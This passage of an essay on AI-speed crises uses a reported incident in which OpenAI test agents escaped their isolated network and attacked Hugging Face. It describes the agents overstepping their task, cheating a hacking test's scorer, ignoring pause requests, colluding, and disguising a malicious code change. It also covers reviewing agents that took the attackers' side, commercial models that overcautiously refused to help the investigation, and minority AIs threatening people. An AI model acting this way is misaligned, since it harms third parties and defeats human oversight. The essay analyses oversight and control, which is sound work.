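Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted the agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the five days to the end of 13 July, or roughly one every six seconds. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

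OpenAI's agents went from a first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until nine days after the intrusion began, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack.

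The case is strong evidence that agents can act faster than an institution understands what they are doing. It is weak evidence that approvals cause delay, because nobody has reported that either company lost time waiting for one. The longest delays were in noticing the problem. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to an incident on 5 July didn't know how much this mattered. Institutions can use AI to shorten this stage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped detect the intrusion, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

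The attackers were also not a unified AI actor. They were mostly trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, and often had tasks that were impossible to solve properly. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. This didn't help the agents, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the same inquiry, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI had also reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, so the case can't show how well a fully defended system would have done.

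The agents also had coordination problems. They got in the way of each other's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause. They developed rules for putting work on hold, vetoing it and saying who owned it, and one agent handed out about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. At one point an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code stopped until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Large groups of AI agents may therefore need something like authorisation too, but it took these agents minutes. A unified AI actor with one aim would presumably need less of it.

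### Approving limits instead of actions

People don't have to approve every action. A minister could approve a goal and some limits, such as "keep the hospital network running, and disconnect any machine you need to, but don't touch systems we don't own". Her AI could then take thousands of actions within those limits at its own speed.

Her remaining work depends on how often the AI refers a decision to her. Suppose defending the network takes as many actions as the July attack did. If the AI refers 1 per cent of them to her, she has 176 decisions to make, which take nearly four working days. If it refers 0.1 per cent, she has about 18, which take three hours. To keep up, she therefore needs an AI that makes nearly all the decisions itself, including which ones to refer to her.

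Like the minister's price for preventing a burn, the limits won't cover every choice that matters. At this speed, the AI will have made the rest before she hears about them.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Issa Rice and Wei Dai distinguish two senses of approving a plan. A plan is "understandable" if a person can grasp the reasons for it, perhaps with an AI's help. It is "evaluable" if she can score it by following a procedure, perhaps with AI assistants, even if she never grasps the reasons. Dai guessed that Christiano meant the second. When decisions must be made quickly, a minister will mostly be relying on the score. Her control is then only as good as the procedure, which she can't easily fix during the crisis because she doesn't know why it produced that score.

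The limits also have to hold. The agents in the July breach were told to use only one specified weakness in a test program. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their task. An aligned AI would have stopped, but a minister who isn't sure hers is aligned needs limits enforced by something other than the AI, such as a network that physically can't reach systems outside the ministry. OpenAI's network was also supposed to be closed, but the agents found a way out.

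### Delegates that bargain

AI could also speed up negotiations between institutions. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series Forethought published in 2026, proposes tools for this, including "automated negotiation". Each party has an AI delegate that learns what the party wants and asks only when unsure about something important. The delegates bargain through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive confidential information from each side without passing it on. They then return with a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs. Forethought thinks such systems could find complicated bargains in minutes.

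Another tool would help governments verify a deal when they don't trust each other to keep it. If one government wants to prove that it isn't secretly building a forbidden AI system, both could appoint an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would read the first government's files, give both sides its answers and then delete its copies. "Fast facilitation" would serve groups of up to about 300 people and do much the same job as the Habermas Machine.

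These are sketches of tools. Forethought acknowledges that high-stakes negotiation needs better security than exists today, and that nobody has solved the problem of making a delegate serve its owner's real interests instead of pleasing the owner. It also expects diplomats to adopt the tools more slowly than businesses, although the tools may matter most in diplomacy. The same tools could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup.

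Even a perfect mediator couldn't secure every worthwhile deal between separate owners. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless somebody subsidises it or forces people to take part, because each side can gain by misstating its valuation. Suppose a chip factory is worth between zero and £100 million to its owner and to a government that wants to buy it, with every value in that range equally likely for each. Without subsidy or compulsion, the best procedure allows the sale only if the government values the factory at least £25 million more than the owner does. This rule misses 44 per cent of the sales that would benefit both sides, but only about 16 per cent of the total gain, because the missed sales are the ones with the smallest gains. A unified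 AI actor that owned both the money and the factory would avoid this loss.

A loss of 16 per cent is bearable, but the governments must also approve their delegates' proposal, which is a bigger obstacle. If negotiating took two of the three weeks in the table and the delegates cut that to minutes, approval would still take a week. With each move taking an hour, the adversary's advantage would fall from 505 moves to 169. The governments could instead agree in advance to accept whatever the delegates settle within certain limits, but each would then have handed over choices, as the minister with the hospital network did.

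### Stopping instead of matching

Christiano gives a simpler reply at the end of his post. A large coalition of humans doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". The July breach supports this. Hugging Face responded to the attack's 17,613 actions by closing the weakness, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped its tests and locked away the model behind most of the attack. Each of these steps took far fewer decisions than the attack did.

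People have to notice the attack, and the stop has to be complete. After the incident on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and deleted the agents' messages, but by 8 July agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. People also need control of the machines. They have it if the agents run in one company's data centre, but may not if copies are running on thousands of computers in many countries. To shut those down, the majority has to act together, although governments should find it easier to agree on a shutdown than on a detailed joint plan.

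A minority can also make stopping it too dangerous. In Christiano's example, 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99 per cent can't usefully make the same threat. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50 per cent. If it refuses, it keeps 99 per cent unless the minority carries out the threat. In this single exchange, refusing is better if the chance that the minority carries out the threat is below 49/99, or about one half. If the minority asks for only 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 9/99, or one in eleven, so a smaller demand is harder to refuse. Giving in would also invite more threats, which is a good reason to refuse more often than this arithmetic suggests.

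Christiano has no strong view on how serious such threats are, but could imagine them being a big deal. He is less worried about an AI that takes reckless risks without wanting to destroy anything, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

### Deciding before the crisis

Institutions can make many of their decisions before an emergency. Forethought argues that some solutions, such as improving slow-moving institutions, are possible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes very rapid. Hugging Face learned this on a small scale when commercial AI models refused to help it analyse the attack. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and now advises others to test such a model and have it ready before an incident.

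A government could prepare decisions in the same way. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a crisis, such as whether the attacker has reached the power grid, which makes 1,024 possible situations. AI could draft a response to each, and an official who approved one every ten minutes would finish in about 21 working days. When a crisis came, the response would already be authorised. With 20 facts there are more than a million situations, and the same official would need about 90 years. So officials have to choose the facts that matter, and an adversary that can read or guess the list will look for a situation it doesn't cover.

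Decisions made in advance can also be better than decisions made quickly. The American government had 13 days to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if the group had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Forethought thinks AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. If crises sped up by the same factor of ten, the 13 days would become about 31 hours. A cabinet that has already debated a blockade for a month may only need to check that its conclusions fit the facts, which people can do in hours.

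### When the adviser and the adversary are the same model

The replies so far all rely on advisers that work for the people they advise. The riskiest case is an adviser built on the same model as the adversary, and the inquiry into the July breach is the clearest example. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had produced about 5 per cent of the activity in the attack.

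Wijk and colleagues found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One transcript showed an agent submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the agent analyzing it didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, reviewing the case, thought the first might have made it sound too worrying. The researchers didn't catch any agent lying, but they can't rule out that some did, and they suspect that reading about agents who colluded may have made collusion come to mind more easily. They also say that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI, so they had to choose between relying on a possibly unreliable adviser and knowing much less.

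An attack by copies of a model is itself evidence against the other copies. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw that makes groups of its agents turn hostile 90 per cent of the time, and the other nine do so 1 per cent of the time. Before any attack, a ministry should put the chance that its adviser has the flaw at 10 per cent. If agents built on the same model then attack it, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 91 per cent

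The ministry would have to stop trusting its adviser when it most urgently needs advice. Even an adviser that isn't hostile could be useless if it misses the same weaknesses that the adversary's other targets miss, or follows instructions that the adversary plants in the text it reads. OpenAI found that its agents didn't reliably distrust goals that came from other agents.

A ministry can reduce the risk by using AI advisers from a different developer, or by running an older and simpler model alongside its best one and investigating whenever their advice differs. Older models are probably less able to deceive people but more likely to miss a clever plan. The ministry also has to know whose model is attacking it, and Hugging Face didn't know that when it chose GLM-5.2.

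### The assumptions that decide it

The adversary's speed matters most when people can't reverse its gains. The July agents took over servers within hours, but Hugging Face recovered its servers within days. A unified AI actor that needs factories, power stations or armies to secure its gains probably needs months, so institutions that can decide in weeks have time to respond. If it can gain a lasting advantage through software alone, for instance by copying itself to places that nobody can find, a two-day delay could be fatal.

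The advisers have to be about as capable as the adversary, and aligned with the institutions they serve. They also have to be independent enough of the adversary that one flaw doesn't affect both. Combining the two assumptions gives four cases:

| | Lasting advantage takes months | Lasting advantage takes days or less |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers are aligned and independent | People can approve the important moves one at a time | People keep up only if they have set limits and emergency powers in advance |
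| Advisers share the adversary's faults | People can investigate slowly and shut the adversary down, if they notice it | People lose unless they can switch off both without AI help |

In the top right case, aided institutions keep up, but AI makes most of the choices during the contest. Whether that counts as human institutions keeping up depends on how much people decided beforehand and whether they can take back decision-making power afterwards. In the bottom right case, the ministry's most useful preparation might be an off switch that works without software and a few people who have practised using it.
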